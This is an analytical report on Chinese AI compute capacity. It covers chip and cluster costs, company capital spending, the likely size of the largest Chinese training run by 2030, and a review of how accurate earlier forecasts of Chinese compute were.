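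Reported prices give lower figures for Chinese chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* calculates that a 400 MW data center could power 520 of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, equal to about 156,000 H100e. Each system has 384 Ascend 910Cs and costs about $8 million, so the hardware would cost $4.2 billion. Construction would add $2.4 billion, for a total of $42,000 per H100e. Huawei's price increases in 2026 would raise this to around $50,000.

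The same building could power about 236,000 H200s. At $450,000 per eight-chip server, the whole cluster would cost $69,000 per H100e. The server price is uncertain, and across ChinaTalk's price range the cluster would cost $53,000 to $75,000 per H100e.

Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 per 950DT chip, which works out to $40,000 per H100e. If servers and networking add another 50%, and construction costs $6 million per megawatt, as ChinaTalk assumes for China, the total is about $82,000 per H100e.

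| Chips | Cost per H100e at Epoch AI's flat rate | Cost per H100e from reported or assumed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | $79,000 | About $50,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | $138,000 | About $82,000 |
| H200, in China | $50,000 | $53,000–75,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, in the US | $32,000 | $25,000 |

The flat rate probably overstates the cost of the 950DT. It implies about $46,000 per chip for servers and networking, more than twice the assumed price of the chip. ChinaTalk's prices probably understate the American cost. They imply $24 billion per gigawatt, and a reader pointed out that Jensen Huang usually says $40 billion to $60 billion. Reasonable working figures per H100e are $80,000 for a new Chinese cluster, $69,000 for H200s and $32,000 for the chips American firms buy.

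These figures still understate the relative cost of the Chinese cluster. If Ascends achieve half the utilization of Nvidia chips, a developer needs twice as many H100e for the same training run, which brings the cost to about five times that of the American cluster. Cheap electricity offsets little of the difference. ChinaTalk estimates that three years of power for the 400 MW site would cost $350 million in China and just under $600 million in the United States, a small saving compared with hardware costs in the billions.

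Chinese clusters should become cheaper. Tencent's Martin Lau expects equipment prices to fall sharply in 2028, according to 郑 (2026), in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*. But frontier clusters are also growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated past growth and projected that a leading cluster in June 2030 would have $200 billion of hardware and need 9 GW of power. Construction would add roughly $100 billion.

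### What the largest companies spend

ByteDance has raised its spending plans several times. In December 2025 it intended to spend $23 billion in 2026, including 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on AI processors (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By May it had raised the budget by at least 25% and was giving a larger share to domestic chips (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). Later that month, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was considering spending up to $70 billion. ByteDance is private, and all of these figures come from anonymous sources.

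| Company | Capital spending in 2026 | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Up to $70 billion | Possibly $100 billion in 2027 |
| Tencent | About $35 billion | Near the current peak through 2027, then lower |
| Alibaba | About $35 billion | Heaviest investment in 2027 and early 2028 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | $725 billion combined | |

The Tencent figure combines 166 billion yuan ($25 billion) for the first three quarters, from Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026), with an estimate for the fourth. The Alibaba figure annualizes its spending over the two most recent quarters, which totaled 118 billion yuan according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). The American total comes from 丁's *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (2026). Baidu also spends heavily on AI. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, quoted by Kok and colleagues, considers it one of the best-placed Chinese firms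 because it invested early in domestic data centers and hardware.

Together, the three Chinese companies are spending up to $140 billion, about a fifth as much as the four American ones but still far more than forecasters expected. Morgan Stanley forecast that capital spending on cloud computing in China would reach $130 billion by 2030, according to Index.vn.

The companies cannot sustain this spending from profits alone. ByteDance earned about $50 billion in 2025 and $20 billion in the first half of 2026, when AI spending pushed its profit down slightly (The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*). Tencent's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, turned negative in the third quarter (Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%*). Alibaba's was minus 34.5 billion yuan (about minus $5 billion). Alibaba reported a large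 net profit for the quarter, but 饶 notes that much of it came from investment gains.

Banks have been willing to lend ByteDance the difference. It asked for $20 billion and attracted enough offers to raise the loan to $29.6 billion, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). 丁 adds that the interest rate was 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark, down from 0.85 on earlier offshore loans. Alibaba raised HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) by selling new shares in August.

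### What AI earns and what start-ups can raise

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The asset manager Evli, citing Bloomberg, gives annualized revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic in July 2026 and $40 billion for OpenAI in August. If the ratio held then, the six Chinese firms were earning roughly $10 billion a year. A full year of that revenue would pay for about 130,000 H100e of new Chinese clusters.

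Chinese AI start-ups account for little of the spending. In 2025, MiniMax had revenue of $79 million and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had $105 million, according to Fortune (2026). Egypt Independent reports that a thin investor base and pressure to show commercial results pushed both companies to go public earlier than their American competitors. Zhipu has since begun a $5 billion offering of shares and convertible bonds, according to iFeng's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). That is about half of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts at nearly $10 billion.

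Start-ups can rent instead of buying. Renting a million H100e for 100 days would cost about $6.9 billion, at the late-November price of $7.19 an hour for a B300 and 2.5 H100e per chip. Zhipu's $5 billion would rent more than 700,000 H100e for a 100-day run, if an owner would sign such a short contract. But the remote-access rule now blocks most rentals of that size abroad. Ho expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to be the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent from their rivals at home.

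The state could also pay. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes DeepSeek as partially state-owned and without a conventional business model, so it may not need to justify a large run with expected revenue. A subsidy of about $48 billion would bring the cost of a million H100e of Chinese chips down to the American level. Beijing could afford that if it made a giant training run a national priority, but neither DeepSeek's ownership nor the government's support for chipmakers is good evidence that it plans to.

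### Too little money or too few chips?

Chinese firms may be spending little because they lack money or profitable uses for AI, in which case allowing more chip sales would make little difference. It would make a large difference if they have the money but can't find enough chips to buy.

There is good evidence that Chinese AI firms earn weak returns. Asia Society finds that text and general-assistant services generate little revenue in China, although customers pay for video generation. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, attributes the industry's weak profitability to firms releasing open models and counting on later revenue. Alibaba's AI research and applications division lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion.

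Cloud computing looks healthier. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 53% in the same quarter, and the division's adjusted profit more than doubled. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects investments in AI computing to pay for themselves within three years. He has an interest in reassuring shareholders, but the revenue growth is consistent with strong demand.

The evidence of a chip shortage is stronger for the largest companies. ChinaTalk attributes an earlier 25% cut in Tencent's capital spending to a lack of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent's capital spending was more than six times what it had been a year earlier. Its revenue had grown by only 8%, so a sudden improvement in its finances cannot explain the increase. Part of the money was prepayment under long-term contracts, which suggests Tencent was trying to secure supplies.

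ByteDance had also set aside about $14 billion for Nvidia chips in 2026 if it could buy H200s, according to a Reuters report cited in GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan*. At ChinaTalk's server price, that would have bought roughly 250,000 H200s, far more than Chinese firms received.

National totals support the same conclusion. Building complete clusters with all 1.1 million H100e that Chinese chipmakers produce in 2026 on the middle path would cost about $55 billion to $90 billion. Three companies are spending up to $140 billion, although some of this goes to ordinary servers and data centers abroad. They could probably outbid everyone else for the whole year's output. Scarcity also raises chip prices, which accounts for part of the apparent shortage of money.

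Alibaba's warning on 19 November fits both explanations. Wu said changes in computing policy around the world might lead the company to lower its target of more than 20 GW of data centers by 2032 and reduce its capital spending somewhat (TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*). Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) attributes Alibaba's lower short-term expectations for cloud growth to chip controls as well.

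However, Alibaba may never have been able to afford the 20 GW target. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of AI data centers at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, which includes power for cooling and other overheads, so 20 GW would cost about $600 billion. Alibaba would need 17 years to spend that much at its present pace. Cheaper construction and ordinary servers would lower the cost, but not enough to make the original plan clearly affordable.

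Alibaba's nearer plans are better evidence of whether it is short of cash than its target for 2032, because a company mainly short of cash would be more likely to cut the spending due in the next 18 months. Alibaba still expects its heaviest investment in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and intends to spend more aggressively on Chinese chips. Wu said that Alibaba's own chip unit, T-Head, would probably supply the vast majority of its new AI chips after 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

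### When would capital become the limit?

As a generous upper limit, one company could spend a full year's capital budget on a single cluster, spread over two or three years so that other projects can continue. That would be about $100 billion for ByteDance, if its budget reaches the level under discussion for 2027, and around $35 billion for Tencent or Alibaba.

In the tightened scenario, ByteDance runs out of chips to buy before it runs out of money. The low path for Chinese production yields 3.3 million H100e between the start of 2028 and mid-2030. A quarter of that, about 0.8 million, would cost $66 billion even if Chinese clusters stayed at $80,000 per H100e.

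The unchanged scenario is a closer call. A quarter of the middle path's output over the same period is about 2.3 million H100e. If the cost per H100e falls by half to $40,000, ByteDance could buy all of them for $93 billion. At today's cost they would come to $186 billion, and ByteDance could afford only about 1.25 million. The result therefore depends heavily on Lau's prediction about prices in 2028, though a halving seems likely if Huawei's later chips deliver the planned gains in computing power.

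Capital becomes the limit in the loosened scenario, because more chips would be available to Chinese firms than they could afford. At the American cost of $32,000 per H100e, $100 billion buys a cluster of about 3 million H100e. If costs halve by 2029, the same sum buys about 6 million. Tencent or Alibaba could afford 1.1 to 2.2 million.

If Washington allowed only H200s, ByteDance could afford at most about 1.4 million of them. McGuire assumed 3 million H200s for 2026 in a Council on Foreign Relations analysis. Complete clusters for that many would cost about $207 billion, well above the total 2026 spending of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba combined.

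These ceilings would rise if Chinese AI revenue grew quickly once better chips arrived, or if the state covered part of the cost. ByteDance would need a much larger budget and several years of saving to match the $300 billion cluster that the 2025 extrapolation implies for 2030.

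## Would Chinese developers commit enough chips to one very large run?

Chinese firms probably have access to about 5.5 million H100e at the end of 2026, the midpoint of the 4 to 7 million range. In 100 days at 40% utilization, about 3,500 H100e could have supplied the training compute that Cunningham estimates for Kimi K3. Those chips are less than a thousandth of the total. The rest belong to other companies, serve customers or run experiments, and a much larger run would have to divert some of them.

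### From the national stock to one run

ByteDance is probably the largest single user of AI chips in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centers with over 24 GW of combined capacity and finds that one company leases a fifth of that capacity. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) identifies the company as ByteDance. The data centers also hold ordinary servers, so ByteDance's share of AI chips could differ, and it may well be higher, since its 2026 capital budget is about as large as Tencent's and Alibaba's combined.

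A fifth would also be in line with Google's share of US computing power. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts Google at about 15% of the world's advanced AI computing power and the United States as a whole at about 75%. It puts China at 15% and DeepSeek at barely 1%, or about a fifteenth of the Chinese total.

ByteDance needs some of its chips to serve customers. Its Doubao models processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026 (陈 and 高, 2026, *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响*). Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends running mostly DeepSeek's small V4 Flash model could handle 11 to 17 trillion a day. At that rate, ByteDance would need 170,000 to 260,000 Ascends, or roughly 85,000 to 210,000 H100e. If ByteDance has a fifth of the national stock, that would be less than a fifth of its chips. This estimate is rough because more than half of Doubao's tokens come from video and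 image models, and ByteDance also needs chips for its recommendation feeds.

In ChinaTalk's workload count, by contrast, training made up only 23% of the estimated capacity that Chinese users needed. But that count includes surveillance systems and business applications, whose operators train few models, so a leading developer should devote a larger share to research. About 40% seems fair for ByteDance. Some of the chips it buys for serving would be of little use in a large training run anyway, such as the 50,000 or more inference chips it reportedly plans to order from the Shanghai designer Iluvatar CoreX (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*).

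Developers use even their research chips mostly for work other than the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, studied MiniMax and Zhipu, whose stock market filings disclose how much they spent on computation for research and development. They estimated the FLOP used to train each model the companies released, converted it into dollars using typical utilization and rental prices, and compared the total with the disclosed spending, allowing one quarter between spending and release. The last column of the table converts their result into a share of chips, assuming that each company put all its final-run spending into a single 100-day run.

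| Company | Research computing bill over a year | Share spent on final runs | Share of research chips in one 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 35% |
| Zhipu (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 45% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 82% |

The shares in the last column are upper limits, because every company released several models. MiniMax's figure is the least certain. Much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because total spending still includes research on Hailuo.

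Cunningham's figures for a domestic program lead to a similar answer. He estimates that developing a model like Kimi K3 would take 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year, and that 27,000 of them could complete the final run in 90 days. The run would therefore use 27% to 54% of the program's chips for those 90 days.

Generating synthetic data with existing models could reduce that share. Yicai reports that ByteDance managers estimate leading American developers pre-train on close to 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic. Producing 100 trillion usable tokens might mean generating 1,000 trillion and discarding the rest. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, and generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. A model of that size would need about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP to generate 1,000 trillion tokens, almost nine times the estimate for Kimi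 K3's pre-training.

### Evidence that developers want larger runs

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). ByteDance appears to be planning a considerably larger model. 陈 and 高 reported on 6 August that it was discussing one with more than 5 trillion parameters. A day later the Financial Times, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that ByteDance was already training a model with up to 10 trillion. According to 凤凰网科技's account of the same report (*外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统*, 2026), the model was in pre-training, which usually takes three to six months, and its exact size would be settled later.

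Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report. Two weeks later, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) still described the plan as early-stage.

ByteDance's public statements fit the direction, though not the number. Zhu Wenjia, a manager in its Seed model division, said in December that the team's core task was still to concentrate limited resources on a larger base model, according to 东方财富网's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026). Zhu expects Chinese chips to support large-scale training, and said ByteDance had already pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on them. Senior managers have also pushed Seed to stop running rival projects in parallel, 陈 and 高 report. This push matters more for the size of a run than a parameter count does, because rival projects split up a company's chips.

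Training a model with 10 trillion parameters need not take an enormous amount of computation. If ByteDance activates the same fraction of parameters per token as Moonshot does, about 370 billion would be active. Training on 35 trillion tokens would then take 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and training on 100 trillion would take 2.2 × 10^26. The higher token count is generous, since Zhu said that the American developers' 200 trillion tokens were several times what Chinese companies use. At 40% utilization, 11,000 to 32,000 H100e could complete the training in 100 days. The most ambitious Chinese run reported so far would therefore use only about 0.2% to 0.6% of the national stock.

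### Reasons to keep runs small

Following the leaders takes fewer resources than overtaking them. A company can copy published methods, hire people who know what worked elsewhere, or train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation probably lets a developer get close to the leaders' general abilities with several times less computation, though not ten times less. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scaling01 places Kimi K3, the product of a modest training run, only 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier, but argues that the true gap is larger.

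But a developer that follows others could also make its final run larger. It already knows which ideas work, so it needs fewer experiments and can put more of its research computation into training. MiniMax's high share fits this explanation, but Zhipu's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

ByteDance has rejected distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told Seed staff in July that copying Claude's abilities would bring the company closer to Anthropic but never let it overtake Anthropic, and that he could accept falling behind for a time. Zhu objects that once engineers add trillions of distilled tokens after pre-training, they can no longer tell whether the pre-training was any good. If the policy lasts, ByteDance has more reason than its Chinese rivals to pay for a very large run.

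The commercial case for a very large run is weaker. Moonshot releases its models' weights, so other companies can serve them without having paid for the training, and competition pushes the price toward the cost of running the model. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers may be aiming for cheap models instead of the most capable ones. ByteDance's video model, Seedance, has brought in much of the company's revenue from selling access to models, and language models account for a small share of usage. One person close to Seed described the plan for a giant model as "like a gamble".

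Small budgets are now a weaker reason to doubt that Chinese developers would commit enough chips to one very large run. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. But Alibaba's spending in 2026 is running at about twice the yearly rate in that plan. DeepSeek's choice to reserve its planned cluster of 160,000 Ascend chips for serving models is better evidence of caution about very large training runs.

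### Several sites and several kinds of chips

Training divides well among many chips, but they have to be closely linked, and China's are scattered. This limits Jensen Huang's argument that China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them because "AI is a parallel computing problem" (from an interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*). The facilities that Everlyn and colleagues mapped average about 24 MW, enough for about 11,000 H100e at Horinger's power use per H100e. Horinger will hold about 2% of the national stock at the end of December, so a run that used 4% would need a site twice as large or a way to train across two sites.

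In the simplest version of training across sites, each site keeps a full copy of the model and learns from different data, and the sites then average their updates. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, each set of updates is 20 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Suppose the developer averages after every 100 million tokens, which 32,000 H100e would process in about nine seconds. Each site would then have to send roughly 18 terabits per second. If the sites averaged one-hundredth as often, 180 gigabits per second would be enough, which dedicated fiber between two data centers in the same province could carry. But averaging less often lets the copies drift further apart, and the model may learn less from the same data.

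Linking sites therefore looks feasible by 2030, though with some loss of efficiency. It would also let a developer use several 100 MW buildings, which Everlyn and colleagues report Chinese operators can build in 12 months.

Different brands of chip are harder to combine in one run, but a developer can divide its other work among them. Cunningham describes several Chinese platforms that send separate jobs to different kinds of hardware, including SenseTime's SenseCore and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink. These platforms help a large run indirectly: if a developer can run its experiments and serve its customers on Cambricon or Iluvatar chips, all its Ascend or Nvidia chips become available for training.

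### Could Beijing gather the chips under one developer?

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* supposes that China starts concentrating its chips in 2026, and that by 2027 a single national project has 10% of the world's computing power, two-thirds of China's 15% share. The group calls this assumption conservative, meaning that it favors China, because the group was arguing that the United States would stay ahead even so.

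China's stock of AI chips was still divided among many companies at the end of 2026, and government decisions that year mostly spread chips across companies. Officials let several internet companies import about 10,000 H200s each, although they could have sent them all to one developer. The state-owned telecom carriers are also building separate clusters. According to Yicai, China Mobile opened a tender in November for 52,160 AI chips, about two and a half times its first such order, and China Telecom is buying 5,248 AI servers for up to 25.8 billion yuan (about $3.9 billion).

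State clusters could nevertheless make a large run easier, because Beijing could lend them to DeepSeek without taking chips from a private company. If China Mobile's chips are each as powerful as an Ascend 950, they will add up to about 26,000 H100e. That is almost as many as ByteDance's model requires under the higher estimate, although a run on Ascends would take about twice as long as one on Nvidia chips.

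Seizing or reassigning private companies' chips would be far more disruptive. Everlyn and colleagues count 345 million monthly users of Doubao. Many of China's best chips are also in foreign data centers, outside Beijing's direct control, and Washington would have good reason to cut off any offshore site that worked for a national project.

Some American analysts expect the state to be more effective than this. *The Weakest Link*, by the US policy group ARI, says China can expand computing capacity rapidly through central planning. Central planning may speed up the building of power stations and data centers, but making rivals give up their chips is a different task. Epoch AI sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that Beijing is taking more interest in advanced AI, which makes a national project by 2030 more plausible than it was in 2026.

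A government could support one impressive run with less than two-thirds of the national chip stock. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have less effect on any single training run than on a whole industry, because a country short of chips can still choose which project gets them first.

### What share could one run take by 2030?

Multiplying the three fractions gives the share of national computing power, including offshore chips, that the largest run would use for 100 days. The fractions are judgments, and nobody has published comparable figures for China.

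| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer's share of national compute | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Part of that available for research | 35% | 40% | 60% |
| Part of the research chips in the final run | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| **Share of national compute in one run** | **1%** | **4%** | **15%** |

The low value is somewhat above the 0.2% to 0.6% estimated for ByteDance's current model because the largest run over four years should be unusually large, even if most developers keep following the leaders and using their chips to serve customers.

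The middle value of 4% assumes that ByteDance or a company of similar size prioritizes scale and divides its research compute roughly as OpenAI and Zhipu have done. Today 4% would be about 220,000 H100e, at least seven times what ByteDance's current model appears to need. Using 4% therefore means forecasting that Chinese developers will change their behavior. For readers who doubt that ByteDance will risk an even larger run, a figure closer to 1% is more appropriate.

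To put 15% of the country's computing power into one run, a developer would have to own over a third of the national stock, move most of its customers and experiments to other chips, and keep a uniform cluster working across several sites. Loans of state-owned clusters could replace part of the developer's own stock. A national project like the one in *AI 2027* could reach 33% if it held two-thirds of the national stock and used half of that for the final run, but the range excludes this case because there is too little evidence that such a project will happen.

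The shares apply to a 100-day run. With the same yearly budget, a developer could do the same computation over nine months using fewer than half as many chips at once. Tighter US controls might raise the share, because a developer needs about the same number of chips to train a competitive model however few the country has. But the developer would still have to serve its customers, and in a shortage that would compete with training for the same chips.

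## How accurate have forecasts of Chinese AI compute been?

Forecasts of Chinese computing power from 2025 and early 2026 were typically off by a factor of about two, and at worst by a factor of four. Most underestimated Huawei, and the main forecasts of chip imports overestimated how many American chips Beijing would let in. These error sizes are rough because the figures used to check the forecasts are also estimates. Epoch AI compiles its Huawei sales figures from outside analysts, possibly including some of the forecasters. ChinaTalk is confident only that its count of 2.8 million H100 equivalents is correct "within an order of magnitude".

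### The H200s that did not arrive

In early 2026 Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the 2023 smuggling forecast, predicted that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The central figure equals 1.1 to 1.2 million H100e, depending on the conversion rate.

| Source | Share of forecast | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | Latest evidence (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
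| Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 | 60% | 650,000–730,000 | At most about 110,000 sold by late October |
| Huawei chips made in China | 25% | 270,000–300,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made illegally abroad | 15% | 160,000–180,000 | No 2026 estimate; about 480,000 smuggled in 2025 |

Grunewald gave very little weight to the possibility that Beijing would block the H200. Without H200s, his other central estimates add up to 128,000 B300-equivalents, below the bottom of his 90% range.

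The US approved more chips than he expected China to import. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that a congressional committee counted 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips approved between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Nvidia was also ready to supply chips, having built about 250,000 new H200s by early March, according to the Institute for Progress. It then reportedly paused production to wait for Beijing and used the capacity for its next generation of chips.

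Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that China had received no H200s as of April. In July a senior US official said that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Grunewald's import forecast would have been nearly right if the 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources said were in Hong Kong had entered mainland China.

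Beijing's 2025 ban on the H20 had given some warning. IFP had reasoned that China could not sustain such a ban and still meet its developers' demand for chips. But Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei, and the developers' needs predicted its decisions poorly.

Grunewald's estimate for Huawei was about three times too low. He was right that Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but half of the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 use slower memory. Without those chips, Huawei's output would be about 500,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), less than twice his figure.

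The two errors nearly canceled out. Chinese designers will produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026 on the middle path. With up to 0.1 million H200s and smuggling at 50% to 100% of the 2025 rate, the total is 1.4 to 1.7 million H100e. That is about 1.3 times Grunewald's total and well within his range. But someone using his forecast to predict the largest Chinese training run would have expected several hundred thousand H200s, which are much easier to combine in one cluster than Huawei's mixture of chips.

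IFP's larger forecast, which the Carnegie Endowment cited in December 2025, was that China would probably buy more than 2 million chips over the next year if Washington lifted all restrictions. Nobody can score this forecast, because Washington kept a volume cap, a fee and licensing conditions. Carnegie thought the important question was whether the United States would sell China a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. By late October, sales had not reached even a few hundred thousand.

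### Counting Huawei's chips

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put China's capacity for advanced chips at roughly 200,000, including both phone and AI chips, TrendForce reported. That figure is too low to include phone chips, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. A week later Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security gave a narrower estimate for AI chips alone, telling Congress that Huawei's "Ascend chip production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200 ...", according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*.

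Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips that year, four times Kessler's upper limit. Kessler's figure was for capacity, which may explain much of the difference. IFP noted in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found foreign dies and memory, and that China might not yet have mass-produced any Ascends domestically. Kessler's figure could therefore have been a fair estimate of how many chips Chinese factories could make from scratch, but it was a poor guide to how many Chinese developers would receive.

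People used the figure for the second purpose anyway. A Washington Examiner article cited it to argue that a ban on American chips would not push Chinese firms toward a domestic competitor, because none existed, though the article also mentioned estimates closer to 1 million. Kessler was more cautious, warning in the same testimony against "a false sense of security" (Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025)).

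Some private analysts did much better. A month before the testimony, Mizuho Securities had predicted shipments of 700,000 Ascends in 2025, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). In September SemiAnalysis predicted 805,000 (The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*). Epoch AI's later estimate is almost identical, but that is weak evidence of accuracy if Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis as a source. In December McGuire still called 800,000 a "very aggressive" assumption, twice the highest public estimates.

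Analysts disagreed about Huawei's 2024 AI chip output even after the year had ended. In early 2025, Blablová and Rahman cited a report that Huawei had made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024. SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends that year.

The forecasts for 2026 were also too low. IFP gave a range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei, taking the low figure from SemiAnalysis and the high one from Bloomberg. At IFP's conversion rate of about 3.8 H100e per B300, that is 235,000 to 606,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e is 3.7 times the low figure and 1.5 times the high one.

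SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall by more than half in 2026 as foreign HBM ran out. Output was higher than forecast because Huawei made chips with slower memory and its stockpile of foreign HBM lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected. The company did not underestimate Chinese HBM production. IFP used SemiAnalysis's HBM forecast to calculate that Chinese production could support 275,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and Epoch AI now estimates that it will support about 240,000 of Huawei's less powerful 950DTs.

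Forecasts can stay in use after the facts have changed. Feith gave IFP's range to the Senate committee in June 2026, months after Huawei began mass-producing the slower-memory chip.

### China's share of the world's chips

The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that China had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, the United States 75% and everyone else 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even allowing for continued smuggling and growing Chinese production.

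The AI Futures Project's forecast of the American share has held up well. The House Select Committee on China (2025) also put that share at roughly 75% that December, and the US accounted for 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. The forecast of China's share looks too high. If the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the total is now about 52 million, and the 2.7 to 4.5 million H100e inside China would be 5% to 9% of it. Including data centers abroad raises China's share to between 8% and 13%, but the AI Futures Project's forecast was based on where chips were located.

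The forecast went wrong mainly because the price gap between Chinese and American computing power widened. The group estimated that Chinese companies were spending a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones and paying about 60% more for the same computing power, which implies that American companies were adding 6.4 times as much computing power. The spending gap has grown only a little, with the three largest Chinese companies spending about a fifth as much as the four largest American ones in 2026. But a new Chinese cluster now costs about 2.5 times as much per H100e as an American one, so the same calculation gives a ratio of about 13 to 1.

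The group expected Chinese costs to rise further if the controls tightened and China relied more on its own chips. The forecast still has a year left, but China's stock would have to grow considerably faster than the world's for its share to return to 15% by the end of 2027.

### Betting on a Chinese run of 10^26 FLOP

In May 2026, the Manifold prediction market *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* gave a 73% chance that this would happen before 2027, up from 71% in April. One trader had bet against it when the market's probability was 86%. Only thirteen people had traded in the market, and some of the trades appear to be automated.

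One trader reasoned that frontier training runs were growing about fivefold a year and that Chinese developers were 15% to 30% of the way to the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But DeepSeek-V3, one of the trader's two examples, used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3% of the threshold. Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, used an estimated 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Training compute grew about 3.5-fold a year between the two models, and at that pace Chinese developers would reach 10^26 FLOP around September 2027.

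The prediction market will probably resolve as "no" on 1 January, even if a Chinese company has already crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold. A "yes" requires a credible public report of a training run inside China, with a clear calculation of its size. ByteDance's model with up to 10 trillion parameters could pass that threshold if the company trains it on enough data. But ByteDance has reportedly trained recent models in Southeast Asia, and it may never disclose how much compute it used.

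Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) asks about Chinese developers rather than sites in China, which avoids the problem of location. Fourteen forecasters gave a median lag of 11.6 months, with a middle half of 6.6 to 16.1 months. The question closed to new forecasts in January 2025 and was still unresolved that July. By September 2025, Epoch AI had estimated xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Even if no Western model had passed 10^26 FLOP before then, the median lag implies that a Chinese model would pass it by early September 2026. No Chinese run with a usable public estimate has come close to that threshold. If a Chinese developer crosses it in September 2027, the lag will be at least two years.

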